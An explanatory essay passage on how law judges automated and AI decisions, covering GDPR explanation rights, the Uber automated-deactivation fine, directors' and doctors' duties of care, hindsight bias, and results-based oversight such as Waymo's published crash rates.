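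The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand, so the Court ruled that the company can't just hand over the algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Nor can the company refuse to explain because the mathematics is too complicated. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK has to be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed this kind of explanation with Chris Russell, soon after arguing that the GDPR gave nobody a right to an explanation.

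Customers can't easily check a short explanation. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the company to disclose the data, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the ranges within which people get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could see whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. The Court of Justice did not adopt these requirements. To verify an explanation, someone like CK mostly depends on the data protection authority, which can demand all the information it needs.

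Austrian law generally denied customers access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The Court held that this was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or a court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. This is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the formula from competitors without letting the company judge its own claim. But it relies on officials having the time and skill to understand a scoring model.

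CK's case then went back to Vienna, because the Court of Justice had only told the Austrian judges what to look for. More than five years had passed since the first ruling in her favour.

### Two letters about the loan

Suppose the owner of the refused firm asks the public lender for an explanation and receives this letter:

> Our automated system assessed your application using your accounts, your credit history and other relevant data, to which it gave appropriate weight. Your risk of default was too high. We cannot disclose further details because our method is confidential.

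The letter is insufficient because the owner does not learn from it what the "other relevant data" were, which facts counted against the firm, or how far the firm was from getting the loan. The lender also treats confidentiality as a reason to stop explaining, when it should have taken the matter to the authority or a court. Attaching the model's full code would not make the letter sufficient.

A better letter might read:

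> Our system refused your application without a member of staff looking at it. It used your accounts for the last three years, your current debts and your repayment history to estimate a 9% chance that you would default within two years. Our limit is 6%. The main reason was that your sales fell from 300,000 to 200,000 euros last year. Your repayment history counted in your favour. If your sales had been 250,000 euros and everything else had stayed the same, the estimate would have been below 6% and we would have approved the loan. If a figure is wrong or we have missed something, you can tell us, and an employee who has the power to change the decision will look at your application again.

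This letter would probably be sufficient, if it is true. It names the data and explains how they led to the refusal and what would have changed the result. It contains no formula and would reveal little to a competitor that the lender could reasonably call a secret. The owner can also act on it, by checking the sales figure against the firm's books or sending in the signed contract that the agent overlooked.

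If something else had driven the estimate, such as the firm's postcode, the same letter would be an after-the-fact rationalization and would fail the Court's test. (Methods for explaining what goes on inside a model have technical limits of their own.)

Even with the good letter, the refusal is lawful only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies. If the lender relies on the contract exception, it has to argue that a fully automated decision was necessary, which is difficult when an employee could have read the file.

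### The fine on Uber

A fine against the ride-hailing company Uber illustrates this distinction. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were closed.

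A French human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, submitted complaints from 171 Uber drivers to the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It examined incidents between 2018 and 2022 and found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions in Article 22 and had not told drivers as much about those decisions as Article 13 requires. The authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros in August 2026. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

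The fine punishes Uber for how it made the decisions. Some of the drivers may have committed fraud or deserved their ratings, but the breach would be the same, because these protections also cover guilty drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes a statement by the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier: "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human."

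This has a big practical advantage, because the authority could act without reconstructing what happened on thousands of car journeys years earlier, which might have been impossible. If it had needed to prove that each deactivation was wrong, Uber would have had a good reason to keep poor records.

The drivers benefit less, because the fine does not go to them and any who want compensation have to claim it separately. A finding that nobody reviewed a driver's case does not clear him of fraud or establish what a reviewer would have decided. If Uber employees had given each case a meaningful review and confirmed every suspension, the same drivers might have lost the same income lawfully.

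### The law at the end of 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, organisations may generally take significant decisions by purely automated means if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The law defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so a clerk's signature should not count if the clerk has not reviewed the decision.

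Article 22C requires "information" about a decision, so the dispute that the EU's judges settled in Dun & Bradstreet could arise again in Britain. British courts may take account of that judgment but do not have to follow it. The main change for a lender in Manchester is that it no longer needs one of the three exceptions for an ordinary automated refusal, but its duties to the borrower afterwards are much the same.

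Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies, notes that this includes decisions in which a human took part. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it matters most for borrowers whose files were read by a human.

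It is unclear whether borrowers can use this right yet. The Act originally made most of its rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it in July and postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The amendments did not change Article 86 or add it to the list of postponed provisions, so on paper the right has applied since August. But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is on that list. A lender could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. A borrower could answer that Article 86 refers directly to an annex that lists credit scoring, and that lawmakers could have delayed the right if they had wanted to.

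Under the amended transitional rules, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. If a state-owned lender counts as a public authority and never redesigns its agent, the owner of the refused firm might not be able to rely on Article 86 until then.

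In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR, replacing the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement of when organisations may make them. The three exceptions would have stayed, but an organisation could have relied on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The public lender would no longer have had to explain why an employee couldn't read the file. The Commission said the change was meant to provide legal certainty. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, feared that automated decisions would become the default in credit and employment, and human intervention a formality.

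The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, moved away from the idea. By March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their compromise text no longer appeared to include the change to Article 22. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a recital in a later version stated that people have the right not to be subject to automated processing except under certain conditions. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament can begin once Parliament has its own position, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The old Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree on a new law.

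A less conspicuous part of the same proposal could matter more for explanations, which people obtain through access requests under Article 15. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for requests that people "abuse" for purposes other than protecting their data. That might cover a request from a borrower who wants to know why the lender refused the loan, perhaps in order to sue. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) narrowed the wording in February, so that the organisation would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. The proposal could also affect workers. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their employment rights.

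### What the recipient can do with an explanation

The judgments have not resolved Edwards and Veale's doubt. Suppose Dun & Bradstreet tells CK, truthfully and in plain language, that her age and address counted against her and that she would have passed if she were ten years older. The explanation might meet every legal requirement and still be useless to her, because she cannot change her age and would probably not move house to get a phone contract.

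According to the Court, an explanation under Article 15 mainly serves to let people express their view and contest the decision. It doesn't have to advise them how to do better next time. By that standard, CK's explanation has some value. She can have her address corrected if the company had it wrong, and she now knows that it used her age, which she can complain about if she thinks this is unlawful discrimination.

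As in administrative law, this answer works well when the agent misread a figure or missed something the owner knows about.

The GDPR helps the owner much less when every figure is correct but the owner disagrees about what the figures mean. Perhaps sales fell because the street was closed for repairs, and the owner is sure they will recover. The GDPR lets the owner explain this to an employee, but it doesn't define what would make the refusal wrong or require the employee to change it. The employee may know only that the model estimates the risk at 9%, which the owner can't check. The owner can at least take the public lender to an administrative court, which a private bank's customers usually can't do.

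Organisations can provide some of the information and money that individuals lack. A driver who learns that his account was closed because of a low rating still knows little about Uber's system, but a union or a human rights group that collects a hundred such answers may see a pattern and can afford a lawyer. This partly answers the criticism that the law leaves people to police systems alone. Such organisations help Uber drivers more than they help borrowers, who rarely know one another and have no union.

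None of these people can tell from an explanation whether the system predicts well. The letter about the loan would be the same if firms with an estimated risk of 9% defaulted 9% of the time, or 2%, or 30%. Under Recital 71, organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures and keep the risk of errors low, but to find out whether the lender does so, someone has to compare its estimates with what borrowers later repaid.

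## Company and professional law: judging a decision by what was known at the time

Nobody knows whether the refused firm would have repaid the loan. But when shareholders sue a company's directors, or a patient's family sues a hospital, the result is usually clear, because the company has lost money or the patient has died. In large parts of private law, judges still ask whether the person took enough care, given what they knew or could have found out at the time, rather than judging the decision by its result.

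### Directors and the business judgment rule

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where judges apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome this presumption by proving disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence in how the directors reached the decision. If they succeed, the directors must show that the deal was entirely fair. If they don't, the judge does not consider whether the decision was wise.

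The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes a Delaware court's view that directors are not liable even for a "stupid" or "egregious" decision if the process was rational or they made a good-faith effort. The usual justification is that shareholders want directors to take risks. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a director who might personally owe millions after an unlucky venture would avoid risky ones. According to Mondaq's *The Disney Decision*, the trial judge in a case about the Disney company rejected basing liability on how good-faith decisions turn out.

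Directors can still lose in court because of how they made a decision. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) as the one case in which Delaware courts made directors with no personal conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness. Jerome Van Gorkom ran Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. In September 1980 he offered it to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share, a price based on what a buyer could finance rather than on what the company was worth. He then called a Saturday board meeting without telling most of the directors what it was about. They heard a 20-minute talk, saw no documents and had no valuation. The finance chief, who had learned of the deal that morning, told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair price range. After about two hours they approved the sale, worth $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement without reading it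 that evening, at a party for the opening of Chicago's opera season.

The shareholders did not obviously do badly. The shares had been trading at about $38, so the premium was roughly 45%, and no rival completed a better offer in the following months. The directors relied on these facts in court, but the Delaware Supreme Court considered only the information reasonably available to them on the day of the meeting. It found them grossly negligent. They had long believed that the market undervalued Trans Union, so they couldn't judge the company's worth from a premium over the market price.

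Insurance for directors became much more expensive after the judgment. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies adopt clauses that protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and these clauses are now standard. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today.

Disney hired the Hollywood agent Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995, and its share price rose 4.4% in a day. Fourteen months later it dismissed him without cause, and he left with about $130 million. Shareholders sued and lost after a 37-day trial. In *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court compared the pay committee's work with best practice, which would have been to give every member a spreadsheet showing what Ovitz would get if Disney dismissed him in any given year of his contract, and to include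 it in the minutes. The committee actually met for an hour, with other business on the agenda, and saw a summary of the terms rather than a draft contract. But two members had worked through the figures with a pay consultant beforehand, and witnesses testified that the others had seen and discussed spreadsheets at the meeting. The court concluded that the committee had known how large the payment could be.

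The Disney committee met for less time than the Trans Union board and kept poor records. It won because some of its members had investigated what the contract might cost and told the rest.

### Trustees and pension managers

A trustee manages property for someone else. In *Harvard College v. Amory* (1830), trustees in Massachusetts had invested a bequest in manufacturing and insurance shares, which lost value. Harvard, which was to inherit part of the money, wanted the trustees to make up the loss. The court refused because every investment carries some risk. It judged the trustees by whether they had behaved as prudent people do with their own money.

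Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a 1994 model law that most American states have adopted, courts must judge trustees by the circumstances at the time "and not by hindsight". They must also consider the portfolio as a whole, so one bad share does not make a sensible mix imprudent. ERISA, a federal statute, holds managers of company pension plans to the standard of a prudent person familiar with such matters, so an amateur's honest effort is not enough.

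A pension manager can avoid liability despite a bad process. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds decided, after a meeting that lasted an hour at most, to remove shares in its former sister company Nabisco from its employees' retirement plan. The shares had fallen steeply, but after the plan sold them, takeover bids pushed the price up. A federal appeal court held in 2014 that the company had not investigated properly, but that it would owe nothing if it could prove that a prudent manager would have made the same decision. The company eventually proved this.

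A government agency in the same position would have lost, because American judges do not uphold an agency's decision on grounds it never used. The difference makes sense because a pension case is about compensation. If a careful manager would also have sold the shares, the carelessness cost the employees nothing. But the judge can only find this out by forming a view of what a good decision would have been, which judges in administrative law try to avoid.

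### Doctors and the limits of professional opinion

English judges have long judged doctors' conduct by what other doctors consider proper. John Bolam fractured his hips when a hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant or restraints, and doctors disagreed about whether either was advisable. The jury found for the hospital in 1957 after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts the practice as proper, even if other doctors disagree.

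The House of Lords reconsidered this test in *Bolitho* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties. Nurses twice reported a serious episode to a senior doctor, who neither came nor made sure that a colleague did. After a third episode his heart stopped. He suffered severe brain damage and later died. The health authority admitted that someone should have come. But only a breathing tube, inserted in time, would have prevented the cardiac arrest, and the doctor testified that she wouldn't have used one. The case depended on whether deciding not to use one would also have been negligent.

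Five experts told the trial judge that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, and three said the symptoms did not call for it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) recounts that the judge had some sympathy for the argument that the tube was the safe option, but would not substitute his own view for that of distinguished experts. The family lost, and the House of Lords upheld the decision.

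But the House of Lords also said that professional support is not always enough. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes Lord Browne-Wilkinson's explanation that a doctor can still be liable if the judge is not satisfied that the supporting opinion is "reasonable or responsible". He expected this to happen very rarely, when an opinion has no logical support. One of his examples was *Hucks v Cole*, in which a doctor knew that bacteria on a patient's skin could cause blood poisoning but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the judges found him negligent because he had knowingly taken a grave risk that he could have avoided easily and cheaply. Patrick's case was less clear, because the tube would have required an anaesthetic and a ventilator, which carry their own risks.

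*The Bolam Test Lives On* objects that in any other kind of case, choosing between competing witnesses is one of a judge's main tasks. This is a good objection, since a judge who sided with the five experts would not have been ignoring medical opinion. But the judge knew that the child's heart had stopped, and the doctor would have had to choose before that happened.

Courts defer less to doctors when a decision depends on the patient's values. Since *Montgomery* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, even if other doctors would not have mentioned it. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limits this duty. A cardiologist did not offer a patient an anti-inflammatory drug because he was not in pain and the diagnosis was uncertain, and the patient later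 died. The court held that doctors decide which treatments are reasonable options, if a responsible body of medical opinion supports their judgment.

Similarly, in the loan example, estimating a firm's risk of default is a technical task, but credit experts have no special authority over how much risk a public lender should accept to support small firms.

### Why people judge badly in hindsight

Experimental evidence suggests that people find it hard to judge a decision without regard to its result. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the students knew the odds in both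 versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

The researchers asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven thought they should not, but their ratings showed the bias too. In another experiment, on gambles for money, participants gave lower ratings to people who had turned down a gamble that would have paid off.

The first experiment had a very small sample of twenty students, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people online and found the effect again. They also no longer had each person rate both versions of a case.

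People who know what happened overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. It differs from outcome bias, which affects how people rate a decision even when they know the odds. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested hindsight bias in negligence judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Their participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter to reduce the risk of a flood. In a group that saw the evidence as if at a planning hearing, 24% wanted the precaution. Another group saw parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood, and 57% found the city negligent for not having taken the precaution. Warning a third group about hindsight bias made no significant difference.

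Rachlinski later argued that this helps explain the business judgment rule and the deference to medical custom. If warnings don't work, it may be better to stop judges and juries from asking whether the decision was right. That is plausible, but the experiments were simpler than a trial. Baron and Hershey told their participants everything the physician knew, while a judge has to work out what was known, so a terrible result can be a useful clue.

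Luck also still affects who ends up in court. A patient must have suffered harm to win a negligence case, so a careless doctor whose patients recover is unlikely to face one.

### Careless people with good files

If courts examine how a decision was made, people can protect themselves by producing evidence of a good process. The law professor Daniel Fischel called *Van Gorkom* one of the worst decisions in the history of corporate law, and predicted that boards would respond by buying outside opinions on whether a price was fair. A board that has already decided can pay a bank for such an opinion, spread the discussion over three meetings and record sceptical questions in the minutes.

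Defenders of these standards can reply that judges look for a real inquiry. The Disney directors won even though their records were untidy. The Trans Union directors could not rely on their finance chief's study, because it estimated what a buyer could finance rather than what the company was worth. The Delaware judges in that case said that directors' reliance on a report must be in good faith, "not blind". *Bolitho* similarly lets a judge reject an expert's opinion if the reasoning behind it makes no sense.

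This reply is only partly convincing, because it took 37 days of trial to establish what the Disney committee had known. Few decisions get that much scrutiny, and even when one does, directors whose company has waived damages for carelessness may have little to lose. Good records will often be enough to discourage a lawsuit, even if no one did the work they describe.

An AI agent makes this problem worse because it can produce a thorough-looking file for every decision with almost no effort. The lender could then no longer treat a long file as a sign that someone had worked hard on it.

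### When the adviser is software

Judges leave decisions to directors, trustees and doctors partly because of their duties and training. Directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they put their own interests first. Trustees owe loyalty to the people whose money they manage. Doctors have years of training and can lose their licences. An AI agent may be more accurate than any of them, but it has no licence or savings to lose. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, warned in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (July 2025) that autonomous systems might cause harm for which no person is legally liable. Giving the agent its own version of the business judgment rule would make that more likely, so any deference should go to the people who chose the agent and supervise it.

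Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and employees, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care. The provision on experts refers to a "person", so it does not fit a board that simply asks a chatbot. A report that an employee prepared with AI fits more easily, but the directors still can't rely on it blindly. If the public lender's board approved its credit agent after a 20-minute demonstration by the seller, it would resemble Trans Union's board. The directors would have a better defence if they had asked how the agent's past estimates compared with what borrowers repaid, even if the agent later performed badly.

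Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a trustee who delegates investment decisions to an agent is not liable for them if the trustee chose the agent carefully, set the terms and reviewed the agent's work. The agent owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. Software cannot owe that duty, so if a trustee delegated to software, the beneficiaries would lose part of their protection unless the company behind the software accepted the duty.

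Doctors may have no responsible body of opinion to rely on when an AI tool is new. In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that existing law encourages American doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. A doctor who follows unusual advice from a machine risks liability if the treatment goes wrong, while one who ignores good advice and gives standard care is usually not liable.

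Juries may not judge a decision only by what was known at the time. In an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), people acting as jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had found the bleed, and 50% if the system had missed it too. The system's answer is relevant if the radiologist saw it, but the jurors also knew that the system had been right. To judge the radiologist fairly, they would need to know how often the system raises false alarms.

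Courts have been less patient with professionals who do not check at all. In a case before the High Court in London in June 2025, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator and stressed that lawyers have to check such research against reliable sources. It could do this because he had a professional duty and a career at stake.

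Judging a decision by what was known at the time is easier when an AI made it. The lender can save the data its agent used and the exact version of the model, and with some systems it can run the decision again. The Disney judges had to rely on what people remembered about a meeting nine years earlier. An agent can also read far more in an hour than a committee can, so there may be fewer excuses for missing something. If the signed contract that made up for the fall in sales was in the firm's application, the agent could have found it in seconds.

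The case for ignoring results is much weaker for AI agents. A board usually sells its company only once, whereas the lender's agent might decide thousands of applications a year.

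## The case for judging AI decisions by their results

If the lender's agent decides thousands of applications a year, a supervisor can compare many similar decisions with what happened afterwards. Some philosophers, doctors and engineers think this comparison should count for more than any explanation. A patient needs the right diagnosis, and a passenger needs to arrive unhurt. In their view, good reasons matter mainly because they tend to lead to good results, so anyone who can measure the results directly needs the reasons less.

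### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case for this view in 2019, when many commentators wanted to keep opaque AI systems out of medicine. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies some patients' moods. Structural engineers, by contrast, understand the causes well enough to explain in advance why a bridge will stand.

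When people don't understand causes well, a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer with drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. About half of the drugs that reach the last phase of testing fail, although their developers presumably had a good explanation of why each one should work. London concluded that hospitals should first ask how accurate an AI system is compared with the alternatives. If they choose a less accurate system because they can follow its reasoning, some patients will go undiagnosed.

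He attached conditions to this. Hospitals should use a system only for the specific task it has been tested for, compare it with ordinary care in trials on real patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam, added that explanations can mislead. Software that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays can produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. If the colour covers a cloudy patch of lung, a doctor will probably assume that the software recognised the cloudiness. But the map shows only the location, and the software may have reacted to something else there, such as the outline of the heart. Ghassemi and her colleagues thought such methods could help developers find faults in a system, but for assurance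 about individual patients they preferred thorough testing, including at hospitals that did not supply the training data.

Later writers have defended explanations on the same practical grounds. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that even a rough explanation can help doctors predict how a system will behave, and so make doctor and software more accurate together. Someone who judges AI by its results can accept this argument because it can be tested. Doctors should be given an explanation, such as a heat map, if they make fewer mistakes with it than without it.

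An objection about fairness is harder to answer. London's examples are about treatments that doctor and patient both want to succeed. When a hospital has one intensive care bed and two patients, an accurate forecast of who will survive doesn't settle who should get the bed. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fair allocation of medical resources requires explanations as well as accuracy. A forecast may also not be enough when doctors want to end treatment against a family's wishes. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, these disputes often arise because nobody has made clear whether the treatment cannot work or the hospital cannot spare it. A better forecast would help only with the first question. The refused loan is more like these cases than like aspirin, since the lender is distributing public money among people who all want it.

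Good results can also mislead. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die more accurately than the alternatives did. But a simpler model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home might have denied these patients the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the network on past records would not have revealed the problem, because the predictions were correct. The researchers noticed it because they could read the rule in the simpler model.

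London answered that the network predicted deaths under existing care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. He was right, but someone first has to notice that these are different tasks, and in this case a readable model made the difference much easier to see.

### How a results-based regime works

A supervisor who wanted to hold the public lender to its results would need to take six steps:

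1. **Choose the result.** For example, the firm repays the loan within two years.
2. **Set a benchmark.** The supervisor might use the repayment record of loans that the lender's staff approved before it had the agent.
3. **Set a threshold.** The agent's loans must default no more often than the staff's did, at the same volume of lending.
4. **Test before use.** The lender runs the agent on old applications and compares its estimates with what those firms repaid.
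5. **Monitor in use.** It repeats the comparison every quarter, because the economy, the applicants and the software all change.
6. **Attach a consequence.** If the agent falls below the threshold, the lender has to switch it off or pay a penalty.

American regulators relied largely on results when they assessed IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in 2017 on 900 patients at ten primary care clinics. They decided beforehand that it should find more than 85% of the patients with significant damage and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It found 87% and cleared 91%, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised it in 2018. The company also accepted liability for the software's errors, so it would still face consequences for mistakes made after the test.

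A product still needs checking after it has passed a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution properly only while the test was running. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

### Performance standards, strict liability and disparate impact

The law already judges results in several ways. One is the performance standard, which tells a maker what a product must achieve and leaves most of the design to its engineers. The American standard for car brakes requires a car to stop from 100 kilometres an hour within 70 metres. Inspectors can measure that on a test track before anyone gets hurt.

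Strict liability applies after the harm. If a company blasts rock and damages a neighbour's house, it pays even if it took every sensible precaution. The judge doesn't have to decide what a careful blaster would have done. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that strict liability also gives the company a reason to ask whether each blast is worth the risk. A company that is liable only for carelessness can blast as often as it likes, provided it is careful each time.

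This approach suits AI because nobody has to work out what it means for software to be careless. It also deals with the worry in company and professional law that an AI agent has no licence or savings to lose, because a company pays the damages. Product liability is a milder version, in which the injured person must prove that the product was defective but not that the maker was at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly extends it to software, including AI, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, so it doesn't help people whose loan applications are rejected.

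Discrimination law can look at results as well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma or good test scores for its better jobs. These requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they had anything to do with the work. The US Supreme Court held that this was illegal even if the company had not meant to discriminate. Workers can begin a case by showing such an effect, which American lawyers call disparate impact, but the employer's reasons often decide the outcome. The employer can still win by proving that the requirement is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless it refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

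Under disparate impact law, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. This makes the law useful against software, which has no intentions for a court to uncover. A credit model that is not given an applicant's race can still refuse one group much more often if it uses postcodes or shopping habits that correlate with race.

The US federal government has turned against this branch of law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give its enforcement low priority, arguing that it pushes employers to balance their workforce by race instead of hiring on merit. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove it from its lending rules, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules applying it to organisations that receive federal money. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law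 in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue over it themselves. Some states also have similar laws of their own.

### Driverless cars

The best evidence for a results-based approach to AI comes from the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside an estimate for human drivers in the same cities:

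| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone was seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The company counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. They exclude motorways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes in the United States are not reported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, rather than 82%.

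Such a comparison is much more informative than a list of accidents. A fleet that doubles in size will probably have more crashes even if its driving improves. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to notice safety problems and treats comparisons that account for miles driven as stronger evidence.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an independent check matters. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports on a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Its researchers counted only those crashes, among the ones companies reported to the government from 2021 to 2024, that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis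 crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did slightly worse than people.

Insurance claims are another check, because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison covering 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features.

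*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), an article from January, before the IIHS study, reports doubts from several researchers. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on slow city streets. The IIHS study partly addresses his first complaint, although its researchers still relied on mileage that Waymo provided voluntarily. His second complaint is a good reason not to apply the figures to motorways, but a weaker objection to a benchmark that excludes motorways.

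Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University noted that Waymo's cars spend about half their miles in California with no passengers, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the relatively serious crashes of driverless and human-driven cars. Somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. But empty cars can't explain why Waymo injures fewer people outside its cars. By the company's count, its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have been in about 93.

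Koopman also worried that a software update could make the cars dangerous overnight, and suggested restarting the mileage count after each major update. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted to know how often remote staff help the cars. It makes no difference to a passenger whether software or a remote employee prevented a crash. But if Waymo later has fewer remote employees per car, its past record will be a poor guide to its future safety.

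Fatal crashes are too rare to support a conclusion, as Waymo's head of safety research acknowledged to Zipper. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, calculated that Waymo's rate of two fatal crashes in 127 million miles was worse than the American average of one death per 80 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash.

On balance, the evidence that Waymo causes fewer injuries on the streets it uses is strong. That evidence doesn't cover Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their mileage. IIHS warns that the federal data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, so a regulator who wanted to apply the six steps to the whole industry would first have to make the other companies report how far they drive.

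Even Waymo, the company with the best results to show, needs reasons to think a new version of its software is ready before it has results for that version. It uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Crash rates arrive only after the cars are on the road, so Waymo uses them to check that argument.

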